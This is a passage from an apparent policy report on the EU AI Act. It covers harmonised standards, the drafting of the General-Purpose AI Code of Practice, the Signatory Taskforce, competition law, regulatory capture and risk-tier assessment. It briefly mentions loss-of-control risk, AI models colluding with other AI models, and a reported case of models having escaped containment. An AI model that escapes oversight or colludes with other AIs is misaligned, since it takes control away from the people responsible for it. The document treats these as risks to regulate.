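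The presumption of conformity covers only the obligations that the standard covers, so a cybersecurity standard would not help a company accused of failing to report an incident. It begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which can be months after the standards body publishes it.

### What the Commission can still make compulsory

Until 27 July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Omnibus deleted that power. Since then, the Commission can assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

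According to the recital, an implementing act to approve codes is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. This is a little circular, because the deleted power was the obvious way to give a code more effect. A better argument for the deletion, absent from the recital, is that companies agree more readily to ambitious commitments if they know that nobody can turn the commitments into law for their competitors, or for themselves after they withdraw. But a company worried about being undercut might have signed more readily if the Commission could have bound its competitors too.

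The amendment also gave the Commission the job of assessing a code, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously, the AI Office and the Board, which represents the member states, assessed codes together. Since every mention of the AI Office in the Act already meant the Commission, the practical change is that the member states now advise on the assessment instead of sharing responsibility for it.

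The text contains two drafting slips. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The recital also cites Article 54(2), which concerns companies' representatives in the EU, evidently in place of Article 55(2). Neither slip should hurt signatories, because the recital makes clear that they can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the present Code is adequate.

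The Commission still has one route to compulsory rules. Under Article 56(9), it may adopt common rules for every provider if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code met that deadline, so the AI Office would now have to declare inadequate a Code that it organised itself, which would take away the document signatories rely on. It isn't entirely clear that a finding made years after the first assessment would count, although the Commission's continuing duty to evaluate codes suggests that it would.

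### How CEN and CENELEC make a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. They write AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, to which the national bodies send experts, many of them from companies. A standard goes through six stages:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the European standards bodies.
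2. JTC 21 writes a draft.
3. National bodies vote and comment on the draft in a stage called the Enquiry.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies approve or reject it in a Formal Vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members adopt it as a national standard.
6. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

In the last stage, the European Commission reviews the standard and can veto its legal effect. The Commission described this review in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. A standard that fails the review can still be good, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

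In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened the approval process for AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft approved at the Enquiry stage can skip the Formal Vote. JTC 21 then addresses the Enquiry comments in the next edition, which it starts preparing as soon as the current one is published. CEN and CENELEC call the shortened process exceptional and temporary. Postponing corrections saves time, but a flaw that a national body has already pointed out may remain in the text that companies use.

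### EN 18286, the first standard under the Act

The draft known as prEN 18286 (the "pr" marks a draft) is now a finished standard, EN 18286:2026, and it has legal effect. It took this long:

- **May 2023:** the Commission requested standards for the coming AI Act. It amended the request in January 2025, after the Act had passed.
- **30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026:** the draft went through its Enquiry, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
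- **June 2026:** CEN and CENELEC approved the standard, as reported in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. They had published it by the end of July.
- **14 October 2026:** it became applicable as a harmonised standard, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

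EN 18286 sets requirements for a company's quality management system. Smith points out that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is a narrower idea than product quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a wider set for high-risk AI systems.

The Act's "high-risk" category is separate from its rules for frontier models and depends mainly on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if the model inside it is small and old. A frontier model falls under the rules for general-purpose models because of what it can do, whatever its buyers use it for. If a company builds recruitment software on another developer's frontier model, EN 18286 helps the company show that it manages its product properly, but gives the model's developer no presumption that it has met Article 55. A model developer that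 sold its own recruitment software would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Voluntarily adopting EN 18286 would also not answer a frontier developer's hardest questions, because a quality management system does not set the tolerance for a test. A developer could have clear responsibilities, complete records and regular internal audits, and still have no agreed answer to how much help with a biological weapon is too much. The standard is useful for organising the work around a test, such as record-keeping and corrective action.

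### A standard for general-purpose models

The Act also provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request them "as applicable" and without undue delay. But in the request that led to EN 18286, the Commission links the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have issued a corresponding request for general-purpose models or a timetable for one.

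The Omnibus briefly raised doubt about whether the Commission still had to request standards for general-purpose models. It gave Article 40(2) a new passage about requesting standards that help companies comply with the high-risk rules and other EU product laws together. Osborne Clarke noted that it was unclear how much of the old paragraph the new passage replaced. If it had replaced the whole paragraph, the duty to request standards for general-purpose models would have disappeared. The text in the Official Journal shows that the EU added the passage to the existing paragraph, so the duty remains.

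A standard for general-purpose models might take roughly as long as EN 18286, which took legal effect about 41 months after the Commission requested it. At that pace, a standard requested in January 2027 would take effect around June 2030. It may take longer, because EN 18286 is a quality management standard, a kind other industries have written for decades, whereas nobody has yet written an accepted standard for measuring dangerous capabilities.

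Without a request for a harmonised standard, the Commission also cannot adopt common specifications. Article 41 allows them only if no standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, it dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights, or it did not comply with the request. A further condition is that the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. An official who wanted common specifications for frontier models as a fallback would therefore need to send a request soon, with a realistic but firm deadline. Article 41 makes no exception for technology that moves too fast for the standards bodies.

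### Whether to standardise now

Legal certainty is a good reason to start work on a harmonised standard. Companies would know in advance which tests satisfy the law, and those that never signed the Code could use the standard too. It would also protect companies if new leadership at the Commission changed its policy of trusting signatories.

A presumption of conformity protects a company even when the test behind it is poor. If a committee had set a pass mark for OpenAI's Critical cyber tier in 2025, before any model had reached that tier, it might well have chosen one that meant little. To object, the AI Office would then have had to argue against a standard the Commission itself had cited. The Commission assesses standards before citing them, but it would have known no more than the committee.

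Comparability is a better argument for acting early, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right pass mark. For the biological evaluations that GovAI found hard to compare, a standard could specify the tools the comparison group may use, the number of attempts allowed and how companies report uncertainty. Results from different companies would then be roughly comparable, even if people disagreed about which results were acceptable. A common test might be a bad one, and companies might train their models to look safe on it. But private tests already have both problems, and outsiders are more likely to notice them when every company uses the same method.

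A committee could require a list of misuse scenarios, a record of each model version tested and a common format for results, while leaving open the disputed scientific questions that others could cite as a reason to wait.

Slow revision is a more serious objection. When a law depends on standards, late standards can delay it, as happened with the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support, partly because harmonised standards were lacking. The final law set fixed dates instead, moving the rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standard either, but their duties began on time, and having the Code probably helped.

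One option is to put the stable parts of a procedure in the standard and the fast-changing tests in a separate document, but the Commission would need some way to check tests that changed after it cited the standard, because it cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026. If the standard let a private body replace the tests freely, the Commission would be granting a legal presumption to tests it had never seen.

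Companies can pay experts to attend years of committee meetings, but most charities and universities cannot. The Act asks participants to ensure balanced representation of interests. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer group ANEC and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

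This is only a partial answer, because liaison organisations can comment in the Enquiry but the national bodies vote. Outsiders also find the work hard to follow, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to improve this. The imbalance would probably be worse for frontier models than for quality management. A consumer group can judge whether a company should keep a complaints log, but it can rarely test whether a cyber evaluation revealed everything a model can do, because most people with that experience work for the developers. The Code has the same problem, since the companies also took part in drafting it.

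On balance, the Commission has good reason to request a standard now, provided the request is narrow. It could cover vocabulary, records, reporting formats and the description of test conditions, which change slowly enough that a standard would still be current after a standardisation process of three years or more. Energy use is also suitable, and Article 40(2) already requires the Commission to ask for work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Risk tiers and pass marks should stay in documents that the AI Office can revise faster.

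Providers may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the Act does not specify what happens if that standard covers only some of their duties. The sensible reading is that the Code remains available for the rest. But a company could lose its main way of demonstrating compliance if a court read the phrase literally, so the Commission should settle the matter in guidelines before it cites the first standard.

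### Revising the Code

For the next few years, most changes to the common procedure will have to go through the Code. The European Commission has said the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027. The Office may propose updates because of new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and may also propose a faster procedure for updating the Code.

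Two years is a long time in frontier AI development. OpenAI published its two cyber tiers in April 2025 and declared a model Critical less than 17 months later. The AI Office can respond to smaller problems between reviews by issuing guidance on concepts in the Code. It could explain, for instance, what "exceptional circumstances" means for a marginal-risk clause. Guidance would be a poor way to introduce a new duty, because companies signed the Code without that duty in it.

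A formal update needs the companies' consent. The AI Office shares the new text with the signatories and invites them to sign it, and any signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. Some companies might leave if an update were much stricter, so the Office has to weigh that risk whenever it proposes one.

A signatory might also stay with the old text and refuse the new one. The Commission has some leverage, because Article 56(6) requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and it could conclude that the old version no longer demonstrates compliance. That would be awkward to tell a company that had kept all its commitments, but otherwise a signatory could keep its obligations as they stood in 2025.

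### Companies that sign nothing, or only one chapter

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in August 2026, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list, and the large Chinese developers are missing too.

Refusing to sign the Code changes how a company proves compliance, but does not reduce its legal duties. Meta has to meet Article 53 for any general-purpose model it places on the EU market. If the model carries systemic risk, Meta also has to meet Article 55, even if it publishes the weights. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require a company that has not signed to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

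The European Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil the Act. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Suppose a developer runs a full risk assessment before each release but none of the lighter evaluations that signatories carry out between full assessments. Its gap analysis might go like this:

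1. The Code calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as a set period or a rise in the number of users.
2. The developer has no such trigger points. It monitors how people use the model and repeats the full assessment whenever it changes the model.
3. The gap is a model that stays the same while its surroundings change, for example because users connect it to a powerful new tool.
4. The developer argues that its monitoring would detect this, and supplies evidence from an earlier case in which it did.

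If the evidence in the last step is strong, the developer has met the duty in a different way, which the law allows. Otherwise, it has to improve its monitoring or add the evaluations. The developer could also argue that a particular measure in the Code goes beyond what the Act demands. That argument is harder for signatories to make, since they have promised to carry out the measure anyway.

The AI Office will know less about the methods of a company that does not sign, so it may send that company more requests for information and for access to its models, throughout each model's life. The company may also have to explain modifications in more detail. A company with a large legal department may accept this to keep its own procedures, but a smaller company would probably find it cheaper to sign.

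The gap analysis also gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity, but it can use the Code as the benchmark when it assesses non-signatories. The legal test is still whether a company complies with the Act, so a non-signatory that departs from the Code has more to explain but is not in breach for that reason alone.

xAI chose a mixture. It signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. For its Article 55 duties it can therefore rely on the Code like any other signatory. For the four duties in Article 53 it has to find its own evidence:

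- **Documentation for the authorities:** the Code's Model Documentation Form is public, so xAI could supply the same information without signing the chapter.
- **Information for other companies:** xAI could show the AI Office the documents that it gives to businesses building on its models.
- **Copyright:** a written policy alone would be thin evidence, so xAI would do well to show that its data collection actually skips works whose rights holders have opted out of data mining.
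- **Training data:** xAI has little freedom in how it writes its public summary, because the Act itself requires every provider to use the AI Office's template.

Signing by chapter lets a company accept the safety commitments even if it objects to the copyright ones, which is useful if it would otherwise not sign at all. It also makes the label "signatory" less informative, because a customer who reads that xAI has signed the Code learns nothing about how the company treats copyright. The AI Office also has to supervise the same company in two different ways.

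## Drafting the rules with the companies that must follow them

Companies that sign the Code accept rules they helped to draft. The AI Office needed their help because they had run the tests and built the safeguards that the Code was meant to describe, and had published only part of what they knew. It tried to use this knowledge without letting the companies write the text. Companies, charities, academics and governments commented on the drafts, and 13 independent experts decided on the wording.

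### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model providers, companies that build on other developers' models, civil-society groups, copyright holders and academics. The drafters expected the safety rules to cover only a few providers, so most participants who commented on those rules would not have to follow them.

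The Office appointed the experts, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), they list independence, including "absence of financial interests", among the criteria for their selection. They led four working groups:

- **Transparency and copyright:** Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert.
- **Assessing systemic risk:** Matthias Samwald. One of the vice-chairs was Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the comparison of frontier AI with established risk management.
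- **Technical safeguards:** Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.
- **Governance inside companies:** Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The three groups on systemic risk together produced what is now the Safety and Security chapter.

Participants discussed each draft in their working groups and sent written comments. The chairs also held separate workshops for providers and met representatives of the member states, then reported back in a plenary meeting and started on the next draft.

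| Date | Stage | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | End of the opening consultation | 427 |
| November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | None |

The second draft came out only about five weeks after the first. In that time, participants wrote 354 submissions, and the chairs read them and revised the text. The final version still missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by almost ten weeks.

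The number of submissions is a poor measure of influence. A trade association and a small charity each count once, and one detailed objection from a company that runs the tests in question may have more effect than fifty general letters. The provider workshops are better evidence. The first took place on 23 October 2024, so the companies could talk to the chairs before there was a draft to defend. The Commission explained that providers were the Code's "main addressees". Providers also kept their places in the plenary.

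### How the performance indicators disappeared

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number, such as the share of incidents a company reports on time, that shows whether somebody is meeting an objective. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must aim for codes that include such indicators "as appropriate". An early guide, *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, described them as an expected part of the codes, alongside objectives and measures.

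The third draft had no numerical targets, and the chairs warned that the final version would have none either. They wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", which meant that a company would have to explain more fully what it had done.

The chairs credited feedback from participants for the changes in the draft as a whole, and said they had tried to streamline and simplify it. They did not say who had objected to the indicators or why.

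Their drafting principles suggest a reason. The chairs wrote that measures should be hard to circumvent, partly by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". Suppose the Code had used the share of serious incidents reported on time as a metric, and two companies each had the same ten events. Company A classifies all ten as serious and reports nine on time, so it scores 90 percent. Company B classifies only two as serious and reports both on time, so it scores 100 percent, although the AI Office has learned far less from it.

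There were reasonable arguments for dropping the indicators, though doing so would also have suited any company that did not want to be judged by numbers. Without them, the AI Office now has to compare companies by reading long documents written in different styles. The chairs could have kept some figures without setting targets for them, for example by asking every company how many events it had reviewed and how many it had classified as serious. With those figures, a reviewer in the example would have noticed the difference between ten and two immediately.

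### How external testing survived

The third draft contained a separate commitment to have independent outsiders assess a model's systemic risks before release, unless the model was safe enough to be exempt. This commitment to external testing was one of the more controversial parts of the draft.

The case for outside evaluation is that a developer has a commercial interest in passing its own test, and an outsider may try attacks that the developer's staff didn't think of. But an outside evaluator needs access to an unreleased model, which creates a security risk and can delay the launch. Few people have the skills to test models on the most dangerous subjects, and some of them already work for developers.

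The final Code kept the duty, with exemptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The chairs moved the provision to an appendix on model evaluations, which signatories also commit to follow. They were merging provisions throughout the Code, and the 16 commitments specific to systemic risk in the third draft became 10 in the final text.

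Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, was among those who welcomed the result. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* also reports that the drafters acted on feedback and widened the range of systemic risks to include risks to fundamental rights. Given its origins, the group is not neutral on whether companies had too much influence, but its account shows that the text could still become stricter after the third draft.

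### The Signatory Taskforce

Questions about how to apply the Code remained after its publication, and the discussion moved to the Signatory Taskforce. Only signatories can join the Taskforce, whereas many participants in the drafting had no stake in any model.

The AI Office chairs it. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, describes the main rules:

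- Membership is optional for signatories, and most have joined.
- The Office must call at least one meeting a year, and members can ask for more.
- Members exchange views on applying the Code and may comment on draft guidance, but the Office still holds its formal public consultations.
- The Taskforce may gather views from outsiders.
- The Office publishes the list of members and high-level summaries of meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality.

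The Taskforce is therefore advisory and cannot amend the Code. What the Office tells Taskforce members in a meeting does not bind a company as the Act does. But because the Office is the future enforcer, a sensible company would have taken its July remarks on marginal-risk clauses as a hint about how it would read the company's framework.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the members and that the group first met on 30 January 2026. By 17 July it had met four times, more than the legal minimum of one meeting a year. According to CADE, the Office used the fourth meeting to explain how data on how people use a released model can supplement pre-release tests. It also went through a measure in the copyright chapter that requires signatories to help rights holders find out about the signatories' web crawlers,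 which collect training data, and whether these crawlers obey instructions to stay away from a site.

The fourth meeting ended with a discussion of how to organise future ones. There seems to be no public record of a fifth, although the Office may have held one and not yet published a summary. The Office has since sent providers its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies therefore have a more immediate reason to be guarded in front of the chair. The Office could reduce this problem by stating which remarks it will treat as technical discussion, but it can hardly promise to ignore evidence of a serious breach.

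The group's composition is a weakness for safety questions. Many signatories on the European Commission's list are small developers, such as Pleias and Bria AI, that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. The Taskforce could therefore reach a consensus that includes companies with no experience of dangerous-capability testing but leaves out Meta, which has not signed.

The rule on outsiders matters for the same reason. Werner notes that the Taskforce resembles the permanent taskforce for the EU's code on disinformation, but the signatories of that code include fact-checkers and civil-society groups as well as platforms. Independent researchers can attend the AI Taskforce only if invited. If the members had to approve each invitation by a large majority, a few companies could keep out a researcher who had embarrassed one of them. Members would also have a fair reason to hesitate,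 since a guest might hear trade secrets. Letting the chair alone invite outside experts, and hearing them in a separate part of the meeting, would address both concerns.

### What competitors may agree on

The Taskforce brings competitors together, and there is an obvious temptation to use it to make agreements as well as to talk. Two companies that would each weaken their safeguards for fear of the other could both do better by agreeing to keep them, but competition law limits what they can agree to.

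Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", where companies coordinate without a formal agreement, for instance by telling each other their plans. Such agreements are void, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

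Agreements that do more good than harm are exempt. The companies have to show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, without asking the Commission to approve it first.

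Technical standards get more generous treatment, because they often help competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard-setting agreement will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

1. Anyone affected can take part in setting the standard.
2. The procedure is transparent.
3. Nobody is obliged to follow the standard.
4. Everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

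The Code fits these conditions well. The call for participants was public, the chairs published their drafts, signing is voluntary, and the text is free online. The Taskforce would fit them less well if it started to write standards itself, because only signatories can join and outsiders see only summaries. Having the AI Office present would not solve this. Under EU case law, encouragement from a public authority does not excuse an agreement that breaks Article 101, and companies escape liability only where the law leaves them no choice.

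Two older decisions show how much the content of an agreement matters. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient ones. Consumers had fewer cheap machines to choose from, but the Commission found that the savings in electricity and the reduction in pollution outweighed this. In 2021 it fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

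AI companies that agreed on minimum safeguards would resemble the washing-machine makers, who set a minimum standard. If they also agreed not to exceed that minimum, perhaps to save everyone the cost, they would resemble the car makers, who set something closer to a maximum.

On this basis, four kinds of cooperation can be ranked roughly by risk. The details of a real case could change the ranking.

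| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main concern | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test method | Low | A method that suits the largest companies and shuts out others | Publish it and let anyone use or improve it |
| Sharing anonymised results | Low to medium | Companies working out how far a rival's unreleased model has got | Have an independent body collect the results and publish them late and in aggregate |
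| Agreeing a common threshold | Medium | Excluding smaller rivals, or discouraging stricter safeguards | Use an open procedure, keep the threshold voluntary and let any company go further |
| Agreeing to delay launches | High | Competitors jointly limiting what customers can buy | Let each company decide alone, or have a public authority order the delay |

Anonymising results is hard in a small industry. Suppose three developers report how often their unreleased models complete a simulated cyberattack, and an evaluator publishes the average, 40 percent. A developer whose own model scored 30 percent can calculate that the other two average 45 percent. With only two developers, it could calculate its rival's exact score, 50 percent. This information would help a developer decide when to launch, but it would be much less useful six months later, when all the models are on sale.

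A common threshold needs more care, because it can decide who gets to sell a model. A threshold that required a testing team of two hundred people would protect large companies from small ones, whatever its effect on safety. But the washing-machine decision suggests that even a binding minimum can be lawful if the benefits are large and the companies can prove them. The appliance makers could do so by calculating kilowatt-hours, but AI companies would find it harder because nobody can yet say how many attacks a given threshold prevents.

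An agreement to delay launches carries the most legal risk, even if the companies reach it informally after a Taskforce meeting. Suppose three developers agreed to hold back models with strong hacking abilities for three months so that hospitals could repair their software. The aim is admirable, but the agreement would limit supply, and the companies would have to show that nothing less restrictive would have worked. A regulator might ask why they didn't give the models to defenders first. Each company can lawfully decide on its own to hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability under the AI Act.

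Competition law gives companies little reason to withhold test methods, but it is a good reason for the AI Office, rather than the companies, to collect sensitive results and propose thresholds.

### Did the companies capture the Code?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises at the public's expense. It doesn't require bribery, or even bad faith. Officials who hear mostly from one side can end up seeing the problem as that side does. As applied to the Code, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

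1. The companies hold knowledge that the drafters and the AI Office need.
2. They had better access to the drafters than other participants had.
3. They gain from weak rules.
4. The Code is therefore weaker than it should be.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because only the developer knows everything about how it trained a model, which tests it abandoned and how the safeguards work. A regulator with many engineers could check some of this itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement. An Office short of staff has to rely more on what developers tell it.

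The provider workshops support the second premise. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had structural advantages throughout the drafting and used them to weaken the Code. Civil-society groups and companies could both attend the working groups and write submissions, but the companies also had the workshops.

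The third premise is true of many rules, but not all. Softer wording in the Code can reduce a signatory's work, because the European Commission mainly checks signatories against the Code. But a company that already pays for strong safeguards may want strict rules for everyone, so that a careless rival can't undercut it. Large companies may also favor expensive rules that small competitors can't afford. Capture could therefore make the Code too burdensome in some places and too weak in others.

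Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the companies had the means and often a motive to weaken the Code. To show that they succeeded, a critic would need to trace a change in the text to the companies' influence and explain why the earlier version was better. The removal of the indicators is the strongest candidate for such a change, but the drafters had a plausible reason of their own for dropping them. External testing stayed in the Code despite the controversy, which is evidence against the claim that the companies succeeded.

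Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records opposing complaints about the Code. Some critics said that the draft had watered down protections for fundamental rights. The heads of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code. Google's Kent Walker agreed to sign but warned that the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of "over-reach". Companies have reason to complain about nearly any binding rule, including one they have already softened, so complaints from both sides don't show that the Code is balanced.

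Defenders of the process point first to the independent chairs, who controlled the wording and had no financial interest in the companies. This is a strong reply to the charge that the companies wrote their own rules. It is a weaker reply to the charge that they shaped the rules through the advice they gave, because an honest chair who asks whether a test is feasible still depends on the answer, and the companies best able to give one are those that would have to run the test.

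Publishing the drafts helped because anyone could compare them and object to a change, and the wider list of risks in the final text suggests that objections sometimes worked. But comparing drafts reveals only what changed. The public record on the indicators describes the new arrangement but does not identify who asked for it, which a critic or a defender would need to know.

The workshops also have a practical defence. According to the third draft, providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure. Engineers are good at finding instructions that sound sensible but cannot work, such as an order to test "all possible uses" of a general-purpose model. A drafter who never spoke to them might write a rule that no company could follow and that therefore protected nobody. This justifies asking companies how to carry out a measure, but it gives them no special authority on how much risk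 the public should accept. A hospital or a consumer group has just as much right to be heard on that question.

A better procedure would separate the two questions. For each important change, the chairs could publish a short entry giving the old wording, the new wording, the main reason for the change and the kinds of participant who asked for it. A company could keep a security detail confidential, but it would have to let the chairs disclose that it objected. The entry on the indicators would have taken perhaps half a page.

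The AI Office also has two sources of advice that did not exist during the drafting. One is the scientific panel, whose experts the Commission appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. This matters for the first premise of the capture argument, because a regulator that knows what to ask depends less on what companies volunteer.

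The other is the Advisory Forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members. In November it elected one co-chair from each group, Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on digital rights. The European Commission reported in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* that members discussed AI companions and AI agents at the same meeting. Neither body is part of the Taskforce, where the signatories discuss the Code's meaning with the Office. The Office could send both bodies its Taskforce agendas in advance and ask for written comments, which would give the companies' critics a say before the Office decides how to interpret the Code.

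## Turning a commitment into a test that every developer applies in the same way

The final Code has no numerical targets, so a company that signs it still has to turn phrases such as "acceptable risk" into a test that a model can fail. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the drafters cut back the detail on risk assessment and put more weight on general principles, and suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research group that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code but still has placeholder sections for a developer to fill in. The problem extends beyond the EU. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for the structure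 of a risk assessment but too little guidance on carrying one out.

Under Commitments 2 to 4 of the Safety and Security chapter, a company starts with a list of dangers and ends with a decision about whether to go ahead. Two careful companies can reach different results at any step.

### Identifying and estimating risks

Under Commitment 2, every signatory has to assess four specified risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's chapter defines roughly as follows:

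- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause, or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

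The company also has to look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter adds lists of possible sources, including 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies, such as lawlessness or collusion with other AI models. The company then decides which of the risks it has listed are systemic. The Code sets no standard for how thorough this search should be.

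For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm might come about. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to the company, and this choice affects how the model is tested. For cyber offence, one developer might describe a lone criminal who uses a public chatbot to break into a small firm, which leads to a test with a chat window. Another might describe a skilled group that runs a hundred copies of the model for a month against the operator of a power grid, which leads to a test with autonomous agents, hacking tools and a large computing budget. Both scenarios are reasonable, but a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

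Under Commitment 3, the company first gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, for instance from research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. The Code gives these methods as examples and lets the company decide how thoroughly to search. The company then evaluates the model itself. Some of this evaluation must be open-ended exploration, because a fixed test finds only what its designers were looking for.

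The evaluations must be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as going beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever providers of such models accept as best. This would be a demanding standard if the industry had settled norms, but it doesn't, so a company and the AI Office can disagree about what best practice is as well as whether the company has exceeded it.

Next, the company traces the steps by which the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code requires both estimates but allows almost any format, from the word "moderate" to a range of percentages and euros. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and a successful attack does €500 million of damage. The model then adds 20 × 0.02 × €500 million, or €200 million, of expected damage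 a year.

A company that reports only "moderate" may have done this calculation or none at all. If it gives the figures, a critic can object that the real number of groups is closer to 200. But all three inputs may be guesses, and a total in euros makes them look like measurements.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Under Commitment 4, the company uses the estimates to make a decision. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable systemic risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria, but only if tiers are unsuitable.

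To follow the Code, Anthropic needs to define a tier for cyber offence in another document, because its public policy has none, and OpenAI needs to add a cyber tier above Critical, because Astra has already reached Critical.

The company still chooses where each tier begins and how to measure it. A measurable threshold could be a score, such as 50 percent on a particular test, or an expert judgment, such as a panel agreeing that the model can run a whole attack alone.

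The company also has some freedom over when it sets its limit on acceptable risk. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before analysing any risks. The Code requires a company to have its Framework approved internally no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. By then the company may have seen most of its test results. If it changes a risk tier in an existing Framework, it has to record the change, the reason and the date. A shared protocol could go further and require companies to set the limit before testing starts.

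The safety margin is the distance a company keeps between a measured result and the unacceptable level. According to the European Commission's chapter, the margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that improves after the assessment. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as a test that failed to bring out an ability, and for safeguards that someone might get around. The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be or whether a company should add it to the test score itself or to the upper end of the score's range of uncertainty.

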